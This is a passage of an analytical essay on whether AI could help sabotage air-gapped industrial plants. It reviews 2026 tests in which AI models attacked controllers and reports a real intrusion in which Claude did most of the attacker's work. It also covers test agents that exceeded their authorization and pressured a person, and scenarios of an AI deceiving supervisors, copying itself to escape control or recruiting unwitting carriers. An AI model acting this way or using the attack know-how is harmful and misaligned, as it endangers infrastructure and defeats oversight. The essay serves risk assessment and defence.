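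Interrupted service has affected far more people. The Ukrainian blackouts lasted hours, and Help Net Security mentions an attack that took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. The Jaguar Land Rover attack stopped factories without breaking their machinery. Ginter and colleagues put the cost of that shutdown to the British economy at $2.5 billion, which makes it one of the most expensive physical consequences of any cyberattack.

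None of the attacks described here is known to have killed anyone. The Saudi case probably came closest, because a petrochemical plant without its safety system may burn or explode when something else goes wrong. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* cites a survey in which 70 percent of IT and OT professionals at energy, oil and gas companies feared that a cyberattack could cause a catastrophic failure such as an explosion. The survey measures concern, not the likelihood of such a failure, but the respondents know their own plants better than most outsiders do.

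Attackers have released harmful material, though so far on a small scale. In 2000 a man with a grudge against a local council in Queensland, Australia, used radio equipment to interfere with sewage pumps, and hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage ran into parks and waterways. He had worked for the company that installed the control system, so he already knew how the process worked. The carbon dioxide from the Israeli food plant went into the open air, where it is much less dangerous than in a closed room.

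The US Environmental Protection Agency requires chemical plants that store large amounts of certain toxic substances to work out what would happen if their largest vessel lost its contents. They may count passive protections, such as walls that contain a spill, but not alarms or automatic shut-off valves. The calculation therefore shows roughly what could happen if an attacker had disabled every electronic safeguard, although the agency designed it for accidents of any cause and it doesn't estimate how likely such a release is. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which was not a cyberattack, killed thousands of people. Several of the plant's safety systems were out of service at the time.

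Since 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required nuclear power stations to protect the computers used for safety, security and emergency response. In Van Dine's worst case, an attacker tampers with a reactor's controls and causes a radioactive release with serious consequences beyond the site. She also warns that attackers could disable alarms or falsify inventories to hide the theft of nuclear material. Investigators have found malware at nuclear sites in Germany and Japan, but she reports no physical damage from it.

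Protection varies widely between countries. In a 2016 index that Van Dine cites, 20 of 47 countries with weapons-usable material or major nuclear facilities scored zero on cybersecurity rules. The index, now ten years old, measured laws rather than what plants did.

Van Dine does not explain how tampering would lead to a release of radioactive material. In a typical power reactor, the tampering would have to defeat several physical barriers. In many designs, the control rods, which stop the chain reaction, fall into the core under their own weight when the power to their magnets is cut. The fuel still gives off heat for days afterwards, and at Fukushima in 2011 it melted after a tsunami knocked out the power for cooling. An attacker would have to prevent cooling for hours while staff tried to restore it by hand, and the radioactive material would still have to escape the containment building.

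## What AI systems have done against industrial control equipment

Many intruders who reached control equipment did no damage, apparently because they did not know which changes would cause it. An AI system that could work that out would make intruders with no engineer on their team much more dangerous. In 2026 several groups tested this ability by connecting AI models to real or simulated control equipment and telling them to attack it. Investigators also described two cases in which real intruders used AI against industrial targets.

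Results in the tests range from success in three of ten attempts to completion of all eight objectives, but the models started in different places and had different information. For an isolated plant, a model's starting place matters more than its success rate.

### A simulated cooling tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and involves a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" has seven steps and focuses on operational technology. In both, the model starts with access to the network.

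In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced. The model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. But according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the IT part of the range, so the failure revealed little about its skill with control equipment.

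A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a real network because they had no defenders or security tools, and models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI also let each attempt run to 100 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write), so a model could try many things that didn't work. An attacker who could make ten such attempts independently would almost certainly succeed at least once, but on a monitored network the first few failures might alert the defenders.

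### Real controllers and simulated processes

Cooling Tower gives little detail about what goes wrong between reaching a controller and affecting a process. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied that stage by connecting four commercial PLCs, each from a different manufacturer, to computer simulations of industrial processes. In the simplest simulation, the PLC kept the water in one tank at the right level, much like the waterworks described earlier. The hardest had four linked tanks. The PLC received readings from the simulation and sent commands back to it, so it worked as it would in a plant, but no real water or heat was involved.

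Each AI agent began with a network connection to one controller. The researchers gave it the controller's address, a description of the process, live readings from the process and the harmful state to bring about. They also provided public software for communicating with industrial equipment and general advice on how to test guesses. The agent did not have the controller's program or a list of what each value in memory did, and it had to find out how the controller communicated. It could change values in memory but not replace the program. It had an hour and 100 actions, and nobody helped it.

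Five models each made three attempts at all 16 combinations of controller and process, 240 runs in total. In 75 of them the agent brought about the harmful state and held it for 30 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accounted for half of these successes:

| Model | Successful runs out of 48 | Combinations solved at least once, out of 16 | Combinations solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
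| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

PLCBench counted refusals as failures, so some of the low scores may reflect safety training as well as lack of skill. GPT-5.5's score is probably not the highest an AI could reach, because the newer Mythos Preview, which PLCBench did not include, succeeded twice as often in AISI's company network test.

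In 98 runs, the agent failed before it obtained a valid reading from the controller. Nearly all of these runs involved the same two controllers, and only GPT-5.5 and Gemini got a reading from either of them. When the researchers replaced the four PLCs with one software controller that used a widely known communication protocol, the agents changed a relevant value in all 60 runs. Zhou and colleagues therefore think unfamiliar equipment slows attackers but isn't a lasting defence. That seems right, because someone has to work out how to communicate with a controller only once and can then build the method into a tool.

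In another 62 runs, the agent changed a value that the process depended on but did not reach its goal. The dairy's heater presents the same difficulty, because its program overwrites a change or reacts against it. The difficulty depended on the process. Of the runs that changed a relevant value, 25 of 34 succeeded with the single tank but only 11 of 33 with the four linked tanks, where the agent had to overfill one tank while keeping another within a narrow range.

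When the researchers repeated 90 of the runs with more detailed readings from the process, successes rose from 38 to 57. Operators need such readings too, so Zhou and colleagues advise plant owners to make sure that access to the readings doesn't include permission to change anything.

The harmful states were fairly mild. In the single-tank process, the agent succeeded if it kept the tank more than 85 percent full, and the controller's protection activated only at 90 percent. A real tank at 86 percent may not be at risk of overflowing. The heating process had a similar margin between the agent's target and the automatic cut-out. The researchers had also confirmed with their own script that every goal was achievable, and an attacker at an unfamiliar plant could not know that.

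PLCBench shows that an AI agent can often discover by experiment how to push an unfamiliar process out of its normal range. This is a substantial part of process knowledge, and the makers of ZionSiphon, the malware aimed at Israeli water plants, seem to have lacked it. PLCBench did not test whether machinery would break or how operators would respond.

### A substation made of software

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five AI models on 81 tasks about modern electrical substations, whose protective devices communicate over a network. In 30 tasks the model had to interpret engineers' configuration files, and in another 30, recorded network traffic. In the other 21 it had to interact with a live device, which the researchers had emulated in software.

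The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 86 percent of the tasks, and the smallest, GPT-5 nano, solved 43 percent. The models were good at reading files but much less reliable with the live device, particularly on more dangerous tasks such as disabling a protective function. They often tried to change read-only values.

The models did much better on the live tasks when they could use software that Keppler and colleagues had built for substations. GPT-5.1 scored 60 percent when it had to write its own commands and 98 percent with the software. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 improved from about 26 to 82 percent. As in PLCBench, the models had more trouble communicating with the equipment than understanding what it was for.

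In CritBench, a live task counted as solved when the right value changed in the emulated device, which had no power lines or transformers connected to it. CritBench therefore measures an earlier step toward physical damage than PLCBench does.

For an isolated plant, the models' skill with files may be the more important result. If somebody brought configuration files out of the plant, a model could help attackers interpret them at leisure, without a connection to it.

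### Eight objectives out of eight

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting company that does a lot of work for the US government, published the most dramatic results on 6 October 2026. It had built an imitation factory in a Virginia laboratory with hundreds of IT and operational technology devices, including real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. The AI models achieved all eight of the company's objectives. Help Net Security reports that in one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the network's outer boundary to acting inside the control zone. In another run, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

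According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the operators gave the models the networks' boundaries and general directions, but no source code, technical documents or specialist guidance.

People approved the models' actions. Help Net Security mentions this only for actions with a physical effect, while InfoCom says the models also had to wait for approval before every exploit. An operator who only approves steps contributes no expertise but can reject a bad idea before it does harm, so the test does not establish how well the models would have done unattended.

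The models recovered from some of their mistakes. One changed the wrong version of an operator's display. When nothing happened on the screens, it found the version in use and took over the display. The same model found that a single SCADA gateway already had trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. Its output described the possibility of sending commands to the controllers while falsifying the operators' screens, as the attackers did at Natanz. An opinion piece, Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, notes that the model inferred this possibility and that no real operator was deceived.

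Firewalls and the separation between parts of the network delayed or blocked some actions, and one controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, a local-control setting prevented the model from starting a motor remotely. This setting had a similar purpose to the lock that staff had left open at the Saudi plant.

"All eight objectives" probably means that the models achieved each one eventually, since the accounts describe runs in which something blocked them. GPT-5.5 has a similar record in PLCBench, where it solved every combination at least once but failed in ten of 48 runs. Booz Allen chose the objectives, built the factory, and has not named the two models it used. Eurasia Review rightly says that others would have to repeat the experiment to show how widely the results apply.

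Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. ExecutiveBiz reports that in a separate study of 18 American and Chinese models, the company argued that the cost, time and expertise needed for advanced attacks are collapsing. But in the same study, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, nine leading models all scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of software, although models did very well on a flaw that the testers had planted.

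That weakness may matter little once an attacker has reached the control equipment. In the factory test, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal means of communication, so they seldom needed an undiscovered flaw. The weakness could matter more for malware that has to spread by itself across well-maintained computers, as the 2009 version of Stuxnet did.

Other security companies have published narrower tests. Forescout used AI to adapt an exploit for industrial equipment, but the AI needed a great deal of help from the company's experts. Frenos tested models on written attack plans, which is further from a real attack than any of the experiments above. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's own AI agent reached the top ten in an industrial security contest organised by Dragos. Contest organisers know that their puzzles have solutions, so a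 high placing is weaker evidence than success on an unfamiliar network.

### Intruders who used AI

The best-documented real case comes from Mexico. An unknown attacker broke into nine government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, according to a report by the security company Gambit Security, summarised by Cybersecurity Dive (2026). The targets included the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to help analyse what had happened at the utility.

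Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. An attacker got into a utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the plant's industrial systems, and identified it as an important target although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documents and made many automated attempts to guess the password. All failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

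Claude did most of the technical work in this intrusion. It wrote a 17,000-line program for use inside the network and kept improving it as the attacker reported what had and hadn't worked. OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data. Dragos estimates that it took hours to develop tools that would once have taken days or weeks.

The AI helped this attacker work faster and recognize what the server was for. An ordinary password stopped the attack before it required knowledge of the industrial process. The attacker could find the server only because the utility had connected its two networks.

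Dragos writes that current AI models provide no novel capabilities specific to industrial systems, and it criticises "fear and hype" about AI attacks on infrastructure. This restraint makes its account more credible, because Dragos sells protection against such attacks and could have gained from exaggerating, though it also recommends more monitoring of industrial networks, which it sells. The later PLCBench complicates Dragos's conclusion, because its agents worked out for themselves how to use unfamiliar controllers. Human specialists could already do this, but it would have been new to the attacker in Mexico.

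On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which describes attackers who search for controllers that are open to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. The attackers use AI to write scripts that can read and change the controllers' memory, and they disguise the scripts as monitoring software. The agencies think the attackers are probably studying their targets and testing their methods so that they can disrupt infrastructure later.

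The advisory does not attribute the activity to any country or group, as TechInformed points out. It also omits how many sites were affected and how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

The agencies say that AI is greatly reducing the expertise and time needed to write such scripts. PLCBench makes this easy to believe, since its agents obtained a valid reading in all 60 runs on a Siemens controller from one of the series that the advisory lists. But a script that works over a network can't affect a controller that isn't connected to one. The agencies advise isolating controllers from the internet wherever possible, and add that owners who let outside companies maintain their equipment may not realise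 that it is exposed.

### Where each attack began

The experiments and the two real cases differ in how much the AI had at the start and how much it had to find out:

| Test or case | What the AI had at the start | What it had to work out | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower (AISI) | Access to a simulated, undefended network | A way through the network to the control equipment | Set the goal |
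| PLCBench (Zhou and colleagues) | A connection to one PLC, a description of the process, live readings and public software | How to communicate with the PLC and which values to change | Set the goal and gave general advice |
| CritBench (Keppler and colleagues) | Files, recorded traffic or a connection to an emulated device, in some runs with special tools | The answer to a question, or how to make a requested change | Set each task |
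| Booz Allen's factory (InfoCom) | The boundaries of connected networks and general directions | What equipment was there, its weaknesses and a way to reach it | Approved exploits and physical actions |
| Mexican water utility (Dragos) | An attacker's foothold in the office network | Which systems mattered and how to enter them | Directed the intrusion |
| Siemens controllers (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) | Public information about the controllers | Scripts that would work on them | Found the targets and used the scripts |

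None of these cases began with the AI outside a physically disconnected network. In every test with a live target, the AI already had a working connection to the control equipment or to another network joined to it. Booz Allen's models crossed from one zone of the factory's network to another, but the zones were separated by firewalls, which let some traffic through, while an air gap leaves no network connection for a model to use.

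Booz Allen's laboratory and the one used for PLCBench were isolated, which protected outside systems from the experiments but did not cut the AI off from its target. GPT-5.5 runs on OpenAI's servers, so the equipment in PLCBench must have relayed each of the controller's responses to the model and the model's next action back. Malware in an isolated plant would have no such link, so it would have to carry its own model or work without one.

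These tests therefore provide no evidence that an AI system could get malware into an isolated facility. They are relevant to how well attackers could prepare and to what happens after a person has carried the malware in.

The results apply most readily to preparing an attack. An attacker who knew which PLC a plant used could buy one, connect it to a simulation and let an AI agent practise on it, which is roughly what happened in PLCBench. The attacker could then put the agent's discoveries into ordinary malware that needs no AI at the target. This might replace some of the controller specialists on a team like Stuxnet's, but the attacker would still need a simulation that closely resembles the real plant.

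An AI that had to learn on site would be in a worse position. In its successful runs, GPT-5.5 typically took 38 actions to reach the harmful state, including some wrong guesses, and the researchers reset the controller and the process after every run. In a working plant, a wrong guess might trip a safety system or alert an engineer, and the attacker could not count on a reset before trying again.

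Speed also matters less behind an air gap. Sixteen minutes is alarming on a connected network because defenders may have no time to respond, but malware in an isolated plant can wait for months. An attacker there needs the first attempt to work, so the relevant figure for GPT-5.5 is the nine combinations it solved every time, rather than the 16 it solved at least once, and it had only three runs at each.

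### Missing defenders and rapid improvement

The tests leave out much of what stops attacks in practice. Nobody was monitoring AISI's networks, and PLCBench had no operators who could switch a pump off by hand. No agent had to overcome a relief valve or other mechanical protection. On this evidence, AI systems can attack weakly protected control equipment over a network, but their chances against a well-run plant are unknown. AISI is building new ranges with active defences, which should provide better evidence.

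The tests also make things harder for the AI in some ways. PLCBench forbade its agents to replace the controller's program, though a real attacker might replace it. AISI expects models would do better still with more than 100 million tokens. Most of the experiments tested one model working alone, whereas a real attacker could combine several models with human experts.

AI systems are improving so quickly that any particular score is out of date within months. AISI tracks this improvement with a collection of smaller hacking tasks, each rated by how long a human expert would need. It estimates the longest task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done considerably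 better than either trend predicted.

AISI cautions that its tasks can no longer be used to find where the newest models begin to fail, because only six take an expert eight hours or more and those models solve almost all of them. It also says it is too early to tell whether the latest jump belongs to a new, faster trend. METR, a research organisation that measures AI progress on software tasks, estimates a similar pace of about four months per doubling, so the overall direction doesn't depend on AISI's choice of tasks.

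AISI's smaller tasks test skills such as finding weaknesses in websites and taking programs apart to see how they work, not skill with pumps or protective relays. For control equipment, the best comparison over time comes from Cooling Tower. *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* (Folkerts and colleagues, AISI, March 2026) reports results on it for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The best of them averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no attempt got beyond three. By May, the newer Mythos Preview was completing all seven in three of ten attempts. Some of that gain may be in ordinary IT skills, since the April version got stuck in the IT part of the range. CritBench and PLCBench used different models on different tasks, so the gap between GPT-5.1's results and GPT-5.5's doesn't measure progress. AI systems will probably get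 better at attacking industrial targets, because the IT part of Cooling Tower and the communication problems in PLCBench both require general hacking skill, but one seven-step range is too little to measure how fast.

Defenders are using the same models. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built an agent with Claude that reconstructs reported attacks so that staff can test their defences against them. PNNL (2026) reports that this is much faster than the usual method. An isolated plant may benefit later than others because someone has to carry the resulting updates across the air gap.

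Better models would help attackers with some parts of the scenario much more than others. They will probably have less trouble with unfamiliar controllers, and they may learn to handle processes as difficult as the four linked tanks. If they almost always succeeded on the first attempt, it would also matter less that they get no second chance inside an isolated plant. But improving a model does not connect it to an isolated plant or give it information about how that plant differs from others.

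## Who could attempt it and how likely success is

How much AI adds to the danger for an isolated plant depends on what the attacker already has. AI would mostly save time for a government with spies and a test site. It could give a small group skills that none of its members has. An AI pursuing its own ends would already have the skills but would need to find people to help it.

The table compares these attackers on what the makers of Stuxnet needed. The entries are judgements based on the cases and tests described so far, not measurements.

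| Need | A state using AI | A small group using AI | An AI acting on its own ends | What AI could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way in | Agents, front companies and unwitting contractors | Perhaps a member who works at the plant | Nobody, until it deceives, persuades or pays someone | Break-ins at contractors' networks, convincing messages |
| Knowledge of the plant | Spies and stolen documents | Little, unless a member has worked there | Whatever somebody has stored online | Help in reading documents, but not documents that never leave the site |
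| Test equipment | Copies of the machinery if necessary | A controller and a simulation | Simulations, and real equipment only if people set it up | Better simulations and a great deal of practice |
| Money | Plenty | Some | None at first | Perhaps some income from paid work or fraud |
| Patience | Years | Usually months | No natural limit, if nobody shuts it down | Long monitoring with little human attention |
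| Programmers | Plenty | Few | Itself | Much of the work |

### A state

A government with a capable intelligence service already has everything listed in the table, so AI would mainly save it work. Stuxnet's core code took perhaps five to ten developers, which any large government can supply. The saving matters more to a government that wants to prepare attacks on many plants, because each plant needs its own code. It also matters to smaller governments that have spies but few specialists in industrial controllers. A spy inside a plant may copy more drawings and configuration files than analysts have time to read, and the models in CritBench were good at reading such files.

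In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify gains like these. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and graded the attackers from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). For each kind of attack, they estimated how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much economic damage follows, first for a world without useful AI and then for attackers who have it. Two of the nine models describe OC4 attackers sabotaging infrastructure, one at a small facility and the other at a large one.

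The estimates for the large facility came from language models playing the part of experts. According to these estimates, the AI systems of autumn 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but much better systems could. The nine human specialists assessed only a ransomware attack, and their estimates of the increase in risk were far higher than those from the language models. The infrastructure estimates may therefore be too low, and AI systems have improved a lot since autumn 2025. However, in both sabotage models, the attacker moves from an office network to the plant's controls, and an air gap removes that path.

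Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect states to build AI agents that plan and carry out attacks without supervision. One reason they give is that threatening to cut off a country's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful means of coercion. The other is that an autonomous agent could retaliate even after an enemy had killed a country's leaders or cut the country off from its networks, which might appeal to small powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. They think competition will push states to field such agents before fully testing them.

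Malware is poorly suited to retaliating against an air-gapped plant, because retaliation has to be prompt and malware that depends on a contractor's laptop to carry it in may take months to arrive. A state could plant the malware in peacetime and leave it dormant, but it would then have to trust code that it can't update or check on. It also might not be able to withdraw the code if the crisis passed. Stuxnet seems to have had this last weakness.

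### A small group

Criminals, extremists or a few angry former employees would gain more from AI than a state would, because they start with less. An AI model can write code, explain an unfamiliar industrial process and practise on a controller that the group has bought. The group would still lack information about the particular plant.

Murray and colleagues left out hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure because they considered them unrealistic. That still seems right for isolated plants, but it looks too strict for utilities whose controllers are open to the internet, since hacktivists with modest skills have reached some of them. Their models showed no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more, which is a reason to be cautious about the common claim that beginners gain the most.

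A group that includes somebody from the plant is a much more serious danger. Someone with inside experience, like the man who released sewage in Queensland, could bring both access and knowledge of the process, and AI could supply any programming skills they lacked. AI would probably add most to an attack on an isolated site in this case. However, an employee who wants to wreck a machine may not need malware. Its main advantage would be to delay the damage, giving the employee a better chance of not being caught.

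Small groups also find it harder to wait. A government can keep an operation going for years while staff come and go, but members of a gang quarrel, lose interest or get arrested. Criminals who want a ransom also can't see whether their malware has arrived, so they don't know when to demand payment.

### An AI acting on its own ends

An AI acting on its own ends would start without human accomplices, but it might need only people who carried the malware in unknowingly. Schneier, in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes a description of the contractors at Natanz as "soft targets with legitimate access", and most of the spying tools that ESET reviewed also relied on unwitting carriers. An AI with internet access could in principle attack a contractor's network much as a human would. If the plant allowed outside laptops or drives, the AI would then have to wait for someone to bring in an infected one, and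 it would not know whether this had happened.

If the AI did need somebody's cooperation, it would have to persuade or pay them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and universities including Oxford, compared AI with several kinds of skilled human persuader. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. Relative to participants who chatted about an unrelated topic, those who talked to elite debaters shifted by 8.3 points and those who talked to AI shifted by about 13. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at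 raising real donations for a children's charity.

The researchers attribute this advantage largely to how much information AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI posing as a colleague or a customer would have to write at roughly human speed to be believed, so it would probably lose this advantage. It would still argue about as well as some of the best debaters in the world, and it could hold many such conversations at once.

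Changing a person's view of a policy is very different from getting that person to commit a serious crime. The participants risked nothing by agreeing with the AI, while an insider at a guarded plant risks prison. Intelligence services often spend months or years recruiting such a person, partly face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test anything like this recruitment, nor did they test deception about the task itself. Deception may matter more, because a technician who believes he is installing an ordinary update doesn't need to be persuaded.

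An AI with money could hire a courier or an engineer for a task that looks harmless, without explaining its purpose. Paying a knowing accomplice would be harder and riskier, since anyone who turned down the offer could report it.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) and disclosures by AI companies describe AI agents that reached real systems and people without authorization during tests in 2026. AISI writes that the agents it tested did this to complete their assigned task, and that it can't yet tell when they understood that their actions were real. One agent tried to pressure a real person into helping it, but the person refused. These events show that an agent may go beyond its instructions. They are much weaker evidence that an agent would form its own hostile plan and pursue it for months.

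Dubber and Lazar worry most about a military agent that escapes control. Its makers would already have given it targets, so it wouldn't need a motive of its own. They describe an agent that copies itself to computers around the world, so that defenders can never be sure they have removed it all. That would give it time and many chances to attack, but copies on the internet would still be outside an isolated plant. They also concede that such a system is weakest at deciding what to do once inside a target without human help.

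Some critics think autonomous agents are too brittle for this work. Others reply that computer networks are unusually easy for software to understand, because every message follows a published format and carries labels. That is a good answer for office networks, but the values in a controller's memory often have no such labels, as in PLCBench.

### Easier targets and quieter means

Any of these attackers would usually do better to attack a connected facility. Someone who wants to frighten the public, extort money or interrupt a service has many to choose from, and can watch what happens and correct mistakes. An isolated plant is worth the extra effort only to an attacker who needs to damage that particular plant. Criminals rarely need to, but governments sometimes do, as when the plant is part of another country's weapons programme.

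Governments also have to consider how the victim will respond. Axios' *The Big One* (February 2026) collects the views of seven former senior officials and security experts on what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, said other states know the United States would respond to a direct attack, and not "necessarily only in cyberspace". Partly for this reason, the experts tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Nakasone suggested that a state that had broken into food or water systems might lose control of an AI agent and cause an outage.

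Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called an attack on an unprecedented scale "assured", perhaps within five years. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, also expects a major attack but thinks it will hit a few specific targets or one industry, since using the best tools on everything would waste them. Both were discussing cyberattacks in general, but Mandia's reasoning applies well to air-gapped sites, because an attack on one takes so much preparation that a government would reserve it for a target it cared about.

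A government that cares enough about destroying the plant may have other ways to do it, as when Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025. Malware suits the narrower case of a government that wants to do damage without starting a war, or at least without admitting that it attacked.

An AI pursuing its own goals would have a less obvious motive. Physical sabotage attracts attention, which an AI would have good reason to avoid while its developers could still shut it down. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes a scenario in which the violence comes only after people have lost control. An AI also depends on electricity, chips and the people who maintain both, so damaging infrastructure could damage the AI itself. It might still attack a facility that threatened it or blocked one of its goals. But copying itself, earning money or misleading its supervisors would usually be safer, and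 none of those requires crossing an air gap.

### Whether a cleverer agent would find a way

An AI that wanted to attack might still fail. In a LessWrong discussion of whether an AI could disable rival AI projects with something like Stuxnet, an engineer who builds hardware and software systems argued that Stuxnet needed a technician or a tricked employee to carry it in, and that a careful owner can prevent the trick by blocking USB ports. In the engineer's view, it took two governments to break about a tenth of the centrifuges, even with a single, known target.

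More generally, the engineer argued that intelligence doesn't remove the need for resources and time, because thinking of a solution is a tiny part of most engineering projects and the rest is building, testing and finding out what went wrong. *Contra EY*, a post on whether an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error, similarly argues against a nanotechnology scenario from Yudkowsky by breaking it into the engineering steps it would require.

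Part of this argument doesn't apply to an attack on a single plant. The plan under discussion had to disable every rival project, including backups and spare hardware, so one failure anywhere would have ruined it. Someone who wants to damage one plant only has to succeed there. People on site could also deliver the malware unknowingly, so the attacker may not need accomplices. But the point about testing still applies, because an attack on an isolated plant may get only one chance.

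The engineer also claimed that some systems are, for practical purposes, impossible to hack. These systems keep their programs in memory that nobody can rewrite from outside, run no other software, accept very few kinds of input, and use several computers that check one another's results. Another commenter replied that this works for something as simple as a machine that plays noughts and crosses, but that a system that has to interpret complicated data and receive regular updates is exposed, if only because an attacker could compromise the people who write the updates. The engineer assumed that anyone with physical access to a machine can compromise it.

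These positions are compatible, and industrial plants contain both kinds of equipment. Most of a control system has to accept new programs and updates, which exposes it to hacking, while mechanical protections cannot be hacked. "Unhackable" therefore reasonably describes some of the last protections an attacker meets, but not a whole plant.

*Memetic Judo #2*, by contrast, argues that an AI would find unsecured ways into "many, perhaps even most places that are supposed to be safe", because nobody has prepared the internet for systematic hacking by such an AI. The 2026 test results make this more believable than when the post appeared, but only for connected systems.

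A much more intelligent agent might find a method that no human has imagined, and listing the known methods and their weaknesses can't rule that out. How much its intelligence would help depends on the obstacle. Many obstacles can be overcome by finding mistakes that people made, such as a reused password or a forgotten modem, and such an agent would be very good at finding them. Other obstacles arise because the agent lacks facts about the facility or a connection to its network. It might infer some of the facts from purchase records or published photographs, but not whether a relief valve has rusted shut. It would need a person to provide the connection, and how easily it could get someone to do so is unknown.

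Some people doubt that humans are much of a barrier. One online commenter pointed out that conspiracy theories have led many people to act on false beliefs. Another answered that such movements depend on true believers and on the company of other followers, and that software may not be able to create either from nothing. An attack on a plant might need only one person, but that person would need access to the plant, whereas a movement can recruit anyone.

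### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 0.3 chance of getting malware into an isolated plant. Once inside, the malware has a 0.5 chance of working as intended without the attackers' help. If it does, there is a 0.4 chance that the attackers understood the process well enough to choose a harmful change, and then a 0.2 chance that the change defeats the plant's protections and damages machinery. Multiplied together, these chances give 0.012, or 1.2 percent per attempt. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

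AI seems most likely to help with two of the steps, acting unaided and process knowledge. If it raised the chance of each to 0.8, the overall chance of success would be 3.8 percent. Even if it made both certain, the overall chance would be only 6 percent, because the chances of entry and of defeating the protections would still multiply to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

To pass it, an attacker has to get better at entry or at defeating protections. Doubling the chance of entry to 0.6 would double the overall chance of success, whatever the other numbers are. Similarly, if the owner fitted a mechanical cut-out that halved the chance of damage, the overall chance would halve, even if the attacker's malware and process knowledge were perfect.

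Repeated attempts make at least one success much more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. The table gives the results. Its last column drops one assumption of independence, as explained below.

| Invented case | One attempt | 20 independent attempts | 20 attempts, if the protections either fail everywhere or hold everywhere |
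|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.2% | 21% | 14% |
| Acting unaided and process knowledge both at 0.8 | 3.8% | 54% | 20% |
| Acting unaided and process knowledge both certain | 6% | 71% | 20% |

### Why steps and attempts are not independent

The 0.2 for defeating the protections could mean that one plant in five has poor protections, in which case 20 attempts on different plants are likely to include a few poorly protected ones. It could also mean that nobody knows whether malware can defeat a certain kind of relief valve, and that there is a one in five chance it can. In that case the answer is the same at every plant that uses the valve, so if malware can't defeat it, the attacker would fail at all of those plants, no matter how many they tried.

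The last column of the table uses this second meaning. There, the chance of success can never exceed 20 percent, however many attempts the attacker makes, and improving the AI from very good to perfect makes almost no difference. Real plants probably fall between these cases, because they share some equipment and differ in how well they maintain it.

An early failure may ruin later attempts, because once defenders find a piece of malware, antivirus companies share it and owners everywhere can look for it. A failure can also teach the attacker something, but only if the attacker hears about it, which is less likely when the malware is cut off from the outside. In the models by Murray and colleagues, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason risk changed. According to the language models that made the estimates, trying more often would increase the risk of getting caught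 and require more infrastructure than attackers have. Twenty serious attempts on isolated plants may therefore be unrealistic for one attacker, though not for all attackers combined.

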